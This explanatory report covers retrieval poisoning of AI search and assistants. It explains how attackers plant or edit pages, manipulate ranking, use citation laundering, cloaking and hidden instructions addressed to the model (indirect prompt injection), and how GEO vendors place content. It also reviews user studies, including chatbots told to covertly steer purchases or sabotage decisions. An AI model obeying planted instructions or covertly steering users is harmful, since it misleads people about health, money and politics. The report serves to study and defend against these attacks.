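# Detecting manipulated retrieved content in AI answers: what users notice and what citations protect against

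## How does an AI answer come to rest on retrieved documents, and where can they be tampered with?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system fetches documents for a question and gives them to a language model, which then writes the answer. ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity work this way when they search the web, and so do Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results. Many companies also use RAG on their own files. RAG gives a model access to information newer than its training data and lets the interface show links, so readers can check where a statement came from.

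Retrieval also lets outsiders bias an answer without changing the model or the user's question, because they can write or alter a document that the system fetches. A manipulated document is a page or passage that somebody wrote, altered or placed to bias an answer.

### From the question to the answer

In an invented example, a man who takes Dravolin, a tablet for high blood pressure, asks an AI system whether he can also take marrowleaf, a herbal supplement for sleep. (Neither product exists.) The correct answer in this example is no, because marrowleaf slows the breakdown of Dravolin, which then builds up in the blood.

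The system begins by turning the user's question into searches. Google's guide for website owners describes "query fan-out", in which the model generates several related queries at once. For a question about a lawn full of weeds, it might also search for the best herbicides. Some systems continue after the first round. According to OpenAI's *Web search* documentation for developers, its reasoning models can run a search, open a page, and search within that page. AWS's *web search* documentation describes how a model can reword its query and try again if the first results fall short. The documents behind an answer may therefore depend on queries the user never typed.

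A search finds far more than the model will use, so the results are ranked to decide which ones reach it. Google's AI features rely on the ranking systems of ordinary Google Search. A system that searches a private collection usually splits its documents into passages in advance, then scores each passage against the question by shared words or similarity of meaning. Only the few highest-ranked passages, called the retrieved passages, go to the model.

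The number of retrieved passages given to the model affects safety. In *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning*, Pereira, Maia and colleagues (2026) planted manipulated passages in test collections and tried 432 combinations of settings, giving the model two, three or five passages. Going from two to five raised the chance of including a manipulated passage by about 9 percentage points. Adding a second, clean copy of the collection pushed manipulated passages down the ranking and partly offset the damage. The choice of model mattered more, with one of the two tested giving the planted answer about 17 points more often than the other. The experiment used only 100 pairs of questions, and the planted texts repeated the wording of the question, so the effects may not be the same size on the open web.

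Finally, the system places the remaining passages in the model's input, next to the question, and the model writes the answer. Suppose five passages remain for the Dravolin question.

| Passage | Where it comes from | What it contains | Link on screen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Medicines regulator's leaflet for Dravolin | A warning not to combine the two, because marrowleaf raises the level of the drug in the blood | No |
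| B | Hospital pharmacy page | Advice to ask a pharmacist before adding any herbal product to Dravolin | No |
| C | Health encyclopedia | A description of marrowleaf and its use for sleep, with nothing about Dravolin | Yes |
| D | Supplement review site (manipulated) | A claim that new studies found the combination safe and that older warnings are out of date | Yes |
| E | Patient forum | One person's account of dizziness after taking both | No |

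The man reads that marrowleaf is a herbal sleep supplement, with a link to C. He then reads, with a link to D, that recent studies found it safe to take with Dravolin at normal doses and that earlier warnings are outdated.

One review site can outweigh a regulator. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) reports that several published attacks need only one planted passage per question, and that some of them word the false claim as a correction of older information. Passage D is worded this way too, which gives a model that is given both A and D a reason to prefer D.

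The man can't tell from the screen that the system also fetched a regulator's warning. He doesn't see the queries, the ranking, or the exact text that the model received. Some of this is recorded. OpenAI's inline citations cover only the most relevant references, but developers can request a separate field that lists every web address the model consulted, which is often a longer list. Google's Gemini gives developers citations that each link a stretch of the answer to a web address, and it returns the search queries in a different field. Whoever builds the interface decides whether users see any of this.

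### How the links get there

A citation is the marker or link that an interface shows as the source of a statement. Retrieval alone doesn't produce one. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, a survey of 134 papers (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025), points out that standard RAG needs an extra mechanism to refer back to its documents.

Systems commonly add citations in one of two ways. The model can write the citation markers as it generates the text, or the system can finish a draft and then attach sources to its sentences in a second pass. The second pass usually looks for documents that match each claim, though some methods, which *C²-Cite* (2026) reviews briefly, use signals inside the model to trace the sources instead.

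*Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared citing sources while writing an answer with adding citations afterwards, using four datasets. On FEVER, a collection of claims for fact-checking, citing while writing scored 94% for citation correctness but covered only 27% of the sources it should have cited. Adding citations afterwards scored 75% and covered 74%. Human raters who checked outputs from all four datasets found made-up or out-of-collection citations in 41% of cases for the first method and 37% for the second. Nearly all of these systems ran on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024. Current commercial systems probably do much better, so the trade-off between precision and coverage is a more durable finding than the scores themselves.

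The choice of citation method would make little difference to the Dravolin answer. A model that cites while writing would probably cite passage D, because it had just used it. A second pass that searches for a passage matching the finished sentence would also choose D, because no other passage contains the claim.

*How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that a model which cites as it writes is reporting what it used. The researchers ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on simple factual questions, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant one. They then swapped parts of the model's internal activity between the two runs and measured how each swap changed the model's preference for opening a citation marker over ending the sentence. Much of the effect came from the shallow cue of whether the same name appeared in both the document and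 the question. The model's internal representation of the answer was not among the most decisive factors. The study tested only one small model on short questions, but it shows that a citation can come from a process that runs alongside the writing of the answer.

Commercial services add their own selection steps, which outsiders know less about. In November 2026, *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews* (Schwartz, 2026) described a new Google document on how the company chooses which pages to link to and how it checks that responses and links are accurate.

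### Where someone can interfere

The simplest attack is to plant a new page. Passage D could be an article that a marrowleaf seller wrote last month and posted on a site that accepts outside contributions. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2025) point out in *The RAG Paradox* that citations also show attackers where to post, because they reveal which sites a system draws on.

Editing an existing page can be harder to spot, because the page keeps its address and reputation. If someone with access to the hospital pharmacy's site changed passage B to call the combination harmless, the man would still see a link to the hospital's site.

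A third route is to manipulate the ranking without changing the wording of any page. Suppose the seller's biased article has been online for years but ranks too low for any model to receive it. Moving it into the top five changes the answer and may push out the regulator's leaflet. Google's spam policy forbids mass-producing pages mainly to manipulate rankings or AI responses.

An attacker can also plant instructions in a page. The page may look ordinary to a visitor but contain hidden text addressed to the model, such as an order to recommend marrowleaf. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. It can work because the model receives the retrieved text and the user's question in the same input.

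An attacker can easily combine these routes. A planted page still has to rank well enough for the system to fetch it, and the attacker may also try to hide the tampering. One way is citation laundering, which makes the answer state the planted claim while citing a trusted source that does not contain it. Another is cloaking, which serves one version of a page to AI systems and another to human visitors.

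In an early demonstration, *PoisonedRAG* (2024), planting five texts per question in a collection of about 2.7 million clean ones produced the attacker's chosen answer 97% of the time. Most attack research still focuses on the documents. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts 64 papers on attacks by where the attacker first acts. In 42 of them, the attacker tampers with the documents before retrieval, and in five, with the search or ranking. Another 16 try to extract private data, which is a different problem. Only one is classified under instructions in retrieved text, but this undercounts such attacks because the survey counts a planted page that carries instructions as planting. Of the 56 papers on defences, only 4 intervene mainly at the documents.

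### A false answer with a correct citation

The word "hallucination" properly refers to false or unfounded content that the model itself produces, though people often use it for any false AI answer. In the Dravolin case, the claim about new studies would have been a hallucination if the model had made it up and no passage had contained it. But the model only repeated what D contains.

A reader who checks the link behind a hallucinated claim has a fair chance of catching the error, because the source usually doesn't contain the claim, but D does contain the claim it is cited for. An honest mistake on a web page would look the same. D is a manipulated document because somebody wrote it to bias the answer, and the text may not reveal that.

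It helps to ask three separate questions about a citation.

A cited document supports a statement in the answer when it contains the same claim, whether or not the claim is true. Most automatic tests of citations measure this support.

In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) drew the distinction between correct and faithful citations. They call a citation faithful only if the document both supports the statement and had a causal influence on it. Readers can't tell from the text of an answer whether a citation is faithful. Van Dort and Heuss give the example of a medical system that recalls a drug interaction from its training and then attaches a document that happens to agree. The citation is correct, but the document had no part in the answer.

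Neither support nor faithfulness shows whether the document is true. Wallat and colleagues note that a wrong answer can have a correct citation when the source itself contains false information.

The link to D passes on support and, if the model did draw on it, on faithfulness too. It fails only on truth, so a developer could perfect both support and faithfulness and the man would still get dangerous advice. The link to C might well fail only on faithfulness, because the page is true and supports the claim but the model had already learned the fact in training and didn't use the page.

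### Measuring who notices

Tests of whether people or programs detect manipulation need two numbers. The hit rate is the share of manipulated cases flagged as manipulated, and the false alarm rate is the share of clean cases flagged as manipulated. If 100 people see the biased Dravolin answer and 60 flag it, the hit rate is 60%. If another 100 see an honest answer and 15 flag it, the false alarm rate is 15%.

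The hit rate, or the share of manipulated answers a reader flags, is a poor measure of detection on its own because anyone can reach 100% by flagging everything. A reader who flags 80% of manipulated answers and 75% of clean ones barely distinguishes between them. A reader who flags 50% of manipulated answers and only 5% of clean ones catches fewer but is much better at telling them apart.

False alarms also matter more when manipulation is rare. Suppose 10 answers in 1,000 are manipulated, and a reader has a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 20%. The reader flags 9 manipulated answers and 198 clean ones. Only 9 of the 207 warnings are right, and most people would start ignoring warnings well before accuracy fell that low.

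Kumar and Sahaym reviewed 21 evaluations of software defences against planted documents and found that 12 did not report the false alarm rate (the share of clean documents wrongly rejected) at the setting the defence actually uses. Their own tests suggest that this rate can be high. One filter, which looks for contradictions between passages, rejected 42% of the clean documents.

The hit rate also depends on the threshold, the score above which a program flags a text. Kumar and Sahaym tested their own detector on manipulated medical texts that they had padded to the length of clean ones. It caught about 68% of them when the threshold was set to allow 5% false alarms, but 1.4% at the threshold it would use in practice.

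## How easily does planted content become a cited source?

Before passage D could mislead the man asking about Dravolin, the marrowleaf seller had to publish it somewhere, the search had to find it, and the model had to use it. Experiments like *PoisonedRAG* skip the first step because the researchers write directly into the collection that the system searches, which a supplement seller can't do with the web. Several groups have tested more of these steps on systems that search the live web, and others have looked for people who already plant content this way.

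### A comment on a page the system already reads

Deep-research agents are AI systems that break a question into many searches and write a long report with citations. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) tested three open-source agents (STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink) on 176 questions across 11 topics, such as antivirus software, dating apps and how to cancel a cable contract. Between 17% and 23% of the pages the agents retrieved came from sites where users write the content. More than half of those pages were on Reddit.

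The same few pages also appeared repeatedly. One YouTube video comparing products appeared for 11 different questions. An attacker can't predict which searches an agent will run, but that matters much less if one thread appears for most of them and anyone can comment on it.

The researchers let the agents run real searches and posted nothing online. Whenever a chosen page came up, their software added about 13 words to its search snippet, praising a product or business that doesn't exist. With one chosen page per topic, the planted words reached the agent in 57% to 76% of runs, and the invented name appeared in 22% to 37% of all reports. The paper's headline range of 38% to 51% is higher because it counts only the runs in which the agent received the planted words.

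In one run, the planted sentence recommended Sol Azteca, a made-up Mexican restaurant in Austin. Co-STORM's report called it "highly recommended" and linked to a real thread in a Reddit community about food in Austin. Without the planted sentence, the agent had cited the same thread for a real restaurant. In an actual attack, a reader who followed the link would have found locals discussing where to eat and one of them praising Sol Azteca.

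Thirteen words make up a large part of a short snippet, which helps the attacker. The researchers therefore also tried planting about 130 words at the end of full Reddit threads, using three pages per topic. The planted text was less than 4% of what the agents retrieved, but the invented name still appeared in 18% to 31% of all reports.

Health questions gave mixed results. On the main test's two supplement topics, the planted text almost never reached an agent, apparently because the results came mostly from health authorities and similar sites. After a draft of the paper circulated, moderators of supplement communities on Reddit reported that people were already trying to plant content there. The researchers then ran 460 questions adapted from such communities, choosing compounds with little reliable evidence. Co-STORM received the planted text in 22% of cases and named a compound that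 doesn't exist in 10%. A person asking about Dravolin would be safer if official pages filled the results, but for supplements they often don't.

All three agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and Zhang and colleagues assumed that a planted comment would survive moderation and get into the search index. To avoid posting falsehoods on the real web, they did not attack commercial agents and only counted the sources those agents cited. User-written sites supplied 12% of the citations from Gemini Deep Research but only 3 of 748 from OpenAI's Deep Research. Some of that gap may come from how OpenAI's system displays sources, but its size suggests that the developer's choices matter a good deal to how often an agent cites user-written sites.

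### Publishing an invention and waiting

Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, tested planted content on the real web. They studied ten AI search systems, four serving mainly the English-language web (ChatGPT, Google AI, Grok and Perplexity) and six serving mainly the Chinese-language web. For each system, they picked the site it cited most among those that would let them publish. In April 2026 they posted 27 articles on nine sites and queried all ten systems every day for a week. The articles covered an invented concept, an invented product and a matter of opinion. Each contained made-up names, phrases or figures so that the researchers could recognise its content in an answer.

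In October, Southern (2026) covered the paper for Search Engine Journal in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, reporting that four English-web tools cited the made-up concept within a week and that the other topics mostly failed. The breakdown by topic confirms both findings.

| Planted topic | Systems that cited it (of 10) | English-web systems (of 4) | Later answers citing a planted page | Later answers repeating a planted detail |
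|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 | 4 | 63% | 32% |
| Opinion | 3 | 1 | 19% | 4% |
| Invented product | 3 | 0 | 36% | 5% |

The last two columns count from the day each system first cited a planted page and leave out systems that never did. Over the whole week and all three topics, 17.5% of answers cited a planted page.

The concept probably did so well because nobody else had written about it, so a system searching for the term had only the planted articles to cite. The opinion topic, by contrast, already had plenty of discussion online. But novelty can't be the whole explanation, because the product was just as new to the web and did much worse. The questions about the product moved on to comparisons and whether to buy it, which may have brought in pages about real products. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment can't separate these causes.

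They then tried ten more inventions, including foods, places and shops, with one post about each on each of three sites. Nine of the ten left a trace in at least one system's answers, and five of the ten systems cited the typical invention. Of 2,100 answers, 32% cited a planted page and 29% repeated a planted detail. Invented things with no competition reached answers fairly reliably, so the failures in the news story don't show that the concept succeeded by luck.

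A false claim planted about Dravolin would compete with other sources, including the regulator's leaflet. None of these experiments planted a claim that contradicted well-documented facts, so they provide little evidence of how often AI answers would cite such a claim over those sources.

A citation also doesn't prove that the planted page shaped the answer. After Perplexity started citing the pages about the invented concept, it cited them in 37% of its answers, but it never repeated a planted detail. The citation may still help an attacker, because the link alone puts the page in front of the reader.

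The choice of site made a large difference. In five matched comparisons, an article on a site that the systems often cited always surfaced before a similar article on a site they rarely cited. The best of the rarely cited sites needed 20 posts before any surfaced, and a self-hosted blog had no citations a week after 40 posts. Attackers therefore have a reason to publish on sites readers already know, and a familiar site name beside an answer offers little reassurance if anyone can open an account there.

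The researchers deleted all their articles after 11 days. Several systems still cited them on day 15, when a reader who clicked the citation would have found nothing.

Companies now sell this kind of placement as generative engine optimisation (GEO), which aims to make a client more visible in AI answers. Liu and colleagues paid one vendor $14 to promote a made-up imaging technique. The vendor published 13 posts on five sites within 28 minutes, and within another hour the Chinese assistant Doubao had cited one of them and repeated the planted details. This was a single purchase on a topic without competition, so it shows that such a service can work but not how often it does.

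### The content-injection barrier

How exposed a system is depends partly on who can publish on the sites it cites. *Exposing Citation Vulnerabilities in Generative Engines* (Mochizuki, Komatsu and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "content-injection barrier" for the difficulty of publishing something through a given kind of publisher. The barrier is low for social platforms and personal sites, where anyone can post, medium for news media and companies, which have some editorial process, and high for government and academic sites. Because the study dealt with questions about political parties, it classed a party's own website separately as a primary source and put rival parties' websites in another group.

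In the Dravolin example, the regulator's leaflet has a high barrier and the patient forum has a low one. The supplement review site might pass as a medium-barrier publisher, although it accepts articles from outsiders.

Mochizuki and colleagues collected 4,200 answers about political parties in Japan and the United States in September 2025. For Japanese parties, 61% to 63% of citations went to the party's own site, depending on the model. For American parties, the share was 44% with OpenAI's GPT-5, 28% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 27% with Gemini 2.0 Flash. Low-barrier sources filled much of the gap in Gemini's answers, supplying 31% of its citations for American parties.

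In a follow-up using 3,861 answers from May 2026, *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes*, Mochizuki, Noguchi and Komatsu (2026) found that GPT-5 had almost stopped citing low-barrier sources (at most 0.1% in either country). Gemini 2.5 Flash still took 13% of its American citations and 17% of its Japanese ones from them, while Claude Sonnet 4 relied most on medium-barrier publishers. All three companies have since released newer models, so the order may have changed. The gap between GPT-5 and Gemini fits the one Zhang and colleagues saw between the two companies' research agents.

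The follow-up also reports that ruling parties are more exposed than opposition parties. For questions about the Republicans, the party's own site received about 1% of citations from Claude and Gemini and 10% from GPT-5. For the other American parties, the share was 21% from Claude, 20% from Gemini and 87% from GPT-5. But most of the other citations for the Republicans went to medium-barrier publishers such as news media, where planting a false claim is still fairly hard. The American opposition group also includes the Green, Libertarian and Constitution parties, which far fewer outsiders write about, so the difference may reflect a party's size more than whether it governs.

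The researchers told each model that the user was politically uninformed and neutral, a well-informed conservative or a well-informed progressive. This personalisation barely changed the mix of barrier levels in the citations. If that holds for real accounts, whose histories are much richer than a written profile, users of every political leaning are about equally exposed to planted sources.

These figures describe the opportunity to plant content and don't show that anyone has done so. They also classify whole websites, although a single site can carry both edited articles and posts by strangers. Liu and colleagues studied the question by opening accounts, and found that 15 of 22 publishing platforms linked to frequently cited sites had low or medium barriers to both registering and posting.

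### Manipulation found in the wild

The most detailed evidence that businesses already do this comes from China. In *GEOHunter*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ordered two articles about a fictitious company from a GEO vendor, then traced accounts that behaved like the publishers, ending up with 3,755 on three platforms. The 1,985 they examined closely had published about 466,000 articles that looked like paid promotion, mostly for ordinary goods and services but also for health products and stock tips. On one platform, Bilibili, the median account had nine followers. Hardly anyone was reading these articles directly, so the network depended on search engines and AI assistants to find them.

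In October 2026 the researchers asked nine assistants for recommendations in categories that the network was promoting. They counted its share of the cited pages in three ways:

- Accounts in the network had written 4.5% of the pages.
- Adding apparent copies on other sites raised the share to 7.2%.
- Adding every page that named the client raised it to 20%, which is an upper limit because it includes genuine coverage.

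All nine assistants cited the network only by the loosest of the three counts, and ChatGPT scored zero on the other two. Baidu's Wenxin scored highest, with 18% on the strictest count, and drew heavily on Baidu's own publishing platform. The questions targeted categories where the network was active, so the results don't represent AI citations in general.

Assistants named the network's clients 52% of the time, compared with 68% for the leading brand in each category. Whether an assistant named a client was unrelated to how many articles the client had published. Some clients are established brands that an assistant might recommend anyway, and Tang and colleagues do not claim that the articles caused the recommendations.

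In one campaign, accounts in the network had for two years been describing a hierarchy of bicycle makers, "one king and four queens", with their client as king. Wenxin repeated the hierarchy in two of three runs and listed pages containing it as sources. Anyone who checked those pages would have found the claim, so, as Tang and colleagues point out, testing whether sources support an answer can't reveal that someone planted the sources. Google's AI Overviews did better, naming an established rival as king and attributing the client's title to commercial promotion.

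Independent evidence could also appear in the answers. When the researchers asked whether a stock-advisory client was reliable, 19 of 25 answers mentioned that regulators had penalized it, despite articles defending the firm.

The campaigns also adapt. In March 2026 a national consumer-rights broadcast in China showed a GEO service getting assistants to recommend a fictitious product. The network's ranked lists became less common afterwards. In September the bicycle campaign switched mostly to other formats, mainly articles that, like Passage D, called existing rankings or AI answers misleading and then gave the client's "real" position.

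Scam shops also appear in AI answers, though their owners may only have wanted to fool shoppers and ordinary search engines. The company Podqi asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity where to buy 151 brands. *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины* (Antipov, 2026) gives the total as 6,795 answers. Podqi looked for sites that impersonated real retailers, traded on the names of defunct ones or sold knockoffs. *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) summarises the results, which The Verge reported. Risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Of the answers that showed a risky site, 57% recommended it, 34% listed it without comment and 9% warned against it. ChatGPT warned most often, in 24% of such answers. Small brands were the most affected, which fits the pattern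 that planted pages do best when few other pages cover the topic.

Podqi's figures cover risky sites, but they don't establish that anyone designed those sites to attract AI systems. The scam-checking service Ask Silver also found fake shops in ChatGPT's answers, as TechSpot's *PSA* (2026) reported in June, but that finding doesn't establish such intent either. According to Landymore, the shops included clones of well-known brands' defunct websites, built to steal bank details. Whether anyone designed the sites to attract AI systems makes little difference to the shopper, because the AI answer presents the fake shop's own site as the place to buy, and the site looks like a real shop.

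In a cruder experiment in June 2026, Reddit users spread a false story that Vice President Vance had bitten President Trump and given him rabies, and AI search tools repeated it. Antipov (2026), in *Вэнс укусил Трампа и заразил его бешенством*, describes how fake posts, screenshots and a sham website helped make the story look credible. DuckDuckGo's AI even claimed that Trump had died of rabies, according to *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* in Tom's Guide.

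Most readers would doubt that story, whatever links appeared beside it. A duller falsehood can be more convincing, even to a professional who checks facts. In *How Google and AI Nearly Made a Seasoned Reporter Spiral*, Elliott (2026) describes finishing an investigation for ProPublica and coming to believe that he had missed something major. He had run into a loop between Google's unreliable AI answers and a fictional website belonging to a real company. The phone numbers listed online for this supposed multinational oil-storage business also belonged to a baklava caterer, a taxi service and an obstetrician's office.

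## Can users tell that an answer has been biased?

Elliott is a professional fact-checker, and the loop still nearly misled him. Most people who read a biased AI answer have less practice at checking facts and less time to do it. The man asking about Dravolin reads a few sentences, sees two links and decides whether to take a supplement with his tablet.

A few experiments have given people an AI system that researchers had tampered with. Some measured only whether participants' opinions or decisions changed. Others asked participants afterwards whether anything had seemed odd, or had them look for manipulation as they read. These results aren't interchangeable, because people who wouldn't question an answer on their own may find many problems with it once a researcher asks.

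### Do biased answers change minds?

A biased answer does little harm if nobody believes it. *FlippedRAG* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people do believe such answers, using an attack on controversial questions. The attack inserts a short string of text into documents that already argue for one side, which raises their ranking without adding new arguments. The three passages that reach the model then mostly agree with one another, so the model summarises a one-sided set.

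In the user study, 54 people asked a question-answering service about three topics, half before the researchers tampered with the documents and half afterwards. None of them knew the purpose of the experiment. They then rated their own opinions from 1 (against) to 7 (in favour).

| Topic | Direction of the attack | Average opinion, clean system | Average opinion, manipulated system | Difference |
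|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetically modified organisms | In favour | 4.88 | 5.55 | +0.67 |
| Corporate income tax | Against | 3.59 | 2.70 | −0.89 |
| Medical aid in dying | Against | 4.70 | 2.66 | −2.04 |

The three gaps average 1.2 points, or 20% of the scale's range, and all three were statistically significant. But the researchers asked for opinions only after people had used the service, so part of each gap could have existed beforehand. With 27 people in each group, existing differences might explain much of the gap on genetically modified organisms, but they are a poor explanation for the two-point gap on medical aid in dying.

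Concern about search rankings predates chatbots. In 2015, Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson published a paper on the "search engine manipulation effect" and how it might affect election outcomes. Users of an ordinary search engine can at least see a list and scroll past the first results, which an AI answer doesn't allow.

In *DiscourseFlip*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) did ask for opinions both before and after. Their attack can bias answers to related questions instead of the question the attacker cares about most. To spread the idea of an AI bubble on the stock market, for example, an attacker could bias answers about Microsoft shares, returns on investment and the dot-com crash. Each answer looks reasonable by itself. In automated tests with ten planted documents per topic, the attack shifted the stance of 12% to 33% of answers to related questions, depending mainly on the software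 that ranked the passages.

The user study measured 81 students' opinions of Joe Biden and the basketball player LeBron James. The published percentages fit three groups of 27. One group used a clean system and another used a manipulated one. Both went through four rounds of questions and answers on each topic. Among the students with the manipulated system, 52% moved towards the planted stance. The average shift was about 1.4 points on a seven-point scale, or 23% of its range. Opinions in the clean group stayed roughly the same.

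That 52% is only 14 people. The researchers' standard instructions also told the test system's model to treat the retrieved text as absolute truth, even where it contradicted what the model had learned in training. A commercial assistant instructed to treat retrieved text more sceptically would probably repeat less of the planted material. Both studies found a shift of roughly a fifth of the scale, but they come from overlapping teams using similar methods, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent results would be.

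Choi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave people artificial decisions that, unlike opinions on assisted dying, had right answers. They presented the paper, *The Illusion of Choice*, at a workshop of ICML, a large machine-learning conference. Some participants used a neutral RAG system and others a manipulated one, and the researchers ran the same comparison with AI agents that decide on a user's behalf. Manipulation lowered decision accuracy by up to 50 percentage points for humans and up to 28 for agents.

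In that attack, the researchers planted documents and also changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model, so that the model would reframe the evidence it retrieved. A marrowleaf seller can publish a web page but can't change the system prompt of a commercial assistant.

An AI assistant's instructions alone can lead many people to the wrong decision. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a survey of research on persuasion and deception by language models, describes an experiment in which people had 30 minutes and 40,000 words of source material to reach a simulated business decision. The share who decided wrongly was 19% with a helpful AI assistant and 56% with one instructed to sabotage them aggressively. Much of the 50-point drop in *The Illusion of Choice* could therefore come from the system prompt, and because that study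 combined the prompt with poisoned sources, it can't separate their effects.

### Noticing without being told to look

The test closest to everyday use is an experiment by Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), *Are You Sure?*, in which 303 people did realistic tasks with AI agents that the researchers had secretly compromised. The researchers presented the tasks as ordinary work, with only the kind of warnings that real products carry.

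Most of the attacks came through material the agent read. One agent wrote a medical report from a tampered patient questionnaire. Another ranked job applicants after reading a CV with a hidden instruction, and a coding assistant recommended a malicious software package because of a poisoned document collection. A few of the nine tasks were less related to biased answers, such as one in which an email agent leaked private information.

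After each person had done three tasks, the researchers asked whether anything in the agent's output had seemed unusual or questionable. They counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing. With only a general disclaimer at the start, the noticing rate was 8.6%, and just 2.7% could also describe what the attack had done. More insistent warnings during the task raised the noticing rate to 20% or 25%, depending on the type of warning.

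Li and colleagues present the 8.6% as a share of participants, but the breakdowns in their tables fit a share of tasks, with 47 reports in 549 tasks. The result is somewhat better when counted by person, since 85 of the 303 participants (28%) reported something at least once, though that count includes people who saw the stronger warnings. The paper is also inconsistent about group sizes. The text gives about 100 people for each type of warning, while the tables give 183 for the disclaimer and 60 for each of the other two. The exact percentages deserve some caution, but people were poor at noticing bias on any reading of them.

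About 87% of the participants used language models frequently or every day, and 75% felt confident that they could spot problems with AI, but the confident ones noticed no more than the rest. People also didn't become more alert when the stakes rose. They rated the medical report as the most dangerous of the nine tasks, at 4.33 out of 5 for severity, yet noticed the attack on it only 7.3% of the time. One participant reported being "more focused on solving problems" than on risk alerts, and the same could happen to the man with the Dravolin question.

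People who rated the agent's correctness low during the task noticed 23% of attacks, compared with 7% for everyone else. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that habitual scepticism protects people. The causation may partly run the other way, since anyone who spots something strange will trust the output less.

The paper also claims an "expert's paradox". Under the general disclaimer, IT professionals noticed 6.8% of attacks and other participants noticed 9.6%. With groups of this size, that difference could easily be chance, so the safer conclusion is that technical expertise didn't help. None of the professionals noticed the malicious software package, which was in their field.

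Every task in the experiment contained an attack, so the false alarm rate is unknown. Some of the people who answered "unsure" might have said the same about an honest agent, so the 8.6% figure may overstate how often people detected an attack. The 2.7% who could describe the attack are less likely to be false alarms.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, in which the bias came from the chatbot's operator rather than from planted documents. In it, 2,012 regular e-book readers chose a book from a real catalogue of about 5,500, using either a search page or a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The software randomly designated one book in five as sponsored, and in some conditions the operator instructed the chatbot to steer people towards those books.

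Afterwards, the researchers asked people whether they had perceived any bias or promotional steering. Those who said yes then picked out the products they thought the system had favoured. The detection score is the share of those products that were sponsored, and people who reported no bias scored zero.

| What people used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
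| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described all books neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and to conceal it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The detection score combines two abilities, noticing that something is wrong and identifying what it is. Most people failed to notice. With the openly persuasive chatbot, 22.3% reported any bias, but 80% of the products those people named were the right ones. With the concealing chatbot, 14.6% reported bias and 68% of the products they named were right. An explicit warning and "Sponsored" labels raised the detection score only to 35%.

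All of these conditions promoted something, so this experiment has no true control either. The neutral chatbot is fairly close to one because it described sponsored and ordinary books in the same way. Based on its published scores, about 10% of its users reported bias. Concealed persuasion therefore raised reports of bias by only about 5 percentage points, while it raised the share of people choosing a sponsored book by 14 points.

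The persuasive chatbot wrote about 67 more words on a sponsored book than on the others, and it rarely made things up. The behaviors most closely associated with success were adding caveats to the competing books and describing them flatly. This kind of bias is hard to notice when readers have never heard of the competing books, whereas they can challenge a false claim if they know better. The omission of the regulator's warning from the Dravolin answer is hard to notice for the same reason.

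These figures don't apply directly to planted documents. An operator shapes every turn of a conversation and can adapt to the user, while a planted page is fixed text that competes with the other retrieved passages, so it is probably less persuasive. It is unclear whether planted pages are also easier to notice, since the user sees the same fluent recommendation in both cases.

The same pattern appeared with earlier, weaker models. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* also covers a 2023 experiment in which people wrote with an AI assistant that favoured one side of an issue. Their belief in that side rose by around 13%, but fewer than 20% of them said the assistant was biased. Even among people whose earlier opinion the assistant contradicted, only 30% said so, although they had an obvious reason to question it.

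### When people look for manipulation

The third group of students in *DiscourseFlip* used the manipulated system for a different task. Gong and colleagues asked them to judge whether the answers looked like normal information or showed signs of deliberate manipulation. The counts below assume the group had 27 students.

| Judgement | Joe Biden | LeBron James |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation, with the real target named | 22% (6 people) | 7% (2 people) |
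| Manipulation, with something else named as the target | 52% (14 people) | 41% (11 people) |
| Nothing wrong | 26% (7 people) | 52% (14 people) |

According to the paper's introduction, over 85% of participants either saw no manipulation or named the wrong target. That figure averages the two topics and combines people who noticed nothing with people who suspected manipulation but misidentified its target. Of the 27 students, 20 suspected manipulation on the Biden topic and 13 did on the LeBron James topic.

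The attack works by biasing answers on neighbouring subjects, so a student who named the wrong person or issue as the target may still have been right about the slant in the answers they saw. Recognising that an answer is slanted is enough for a reader deciding whether to rely on it. Knowing the target matters more to a company that wants to find and remove the planted documents, because it would otherwise start searching in the wrong place.

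A bigger problem is that this group never saw a clean answer. People told to look for manipulation tend to find some, and an honest answer about a divisive politician can look slanted to anyone who disagrees with it, so we can't tell how much of the 74% on the Biden topic was real detection. The researchers had a group using a clean system, but asked it only for opinions. Asking a further group on the clean system the detection question would have shown the false alarm rate.

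The group was also very small. With 6 people out of 27, the true rate could plausibly be between about 11% and 41%, and with 2 out of 27, between about 2% and 23%. The difference between the two topics may be real, but it amounts to only four people.

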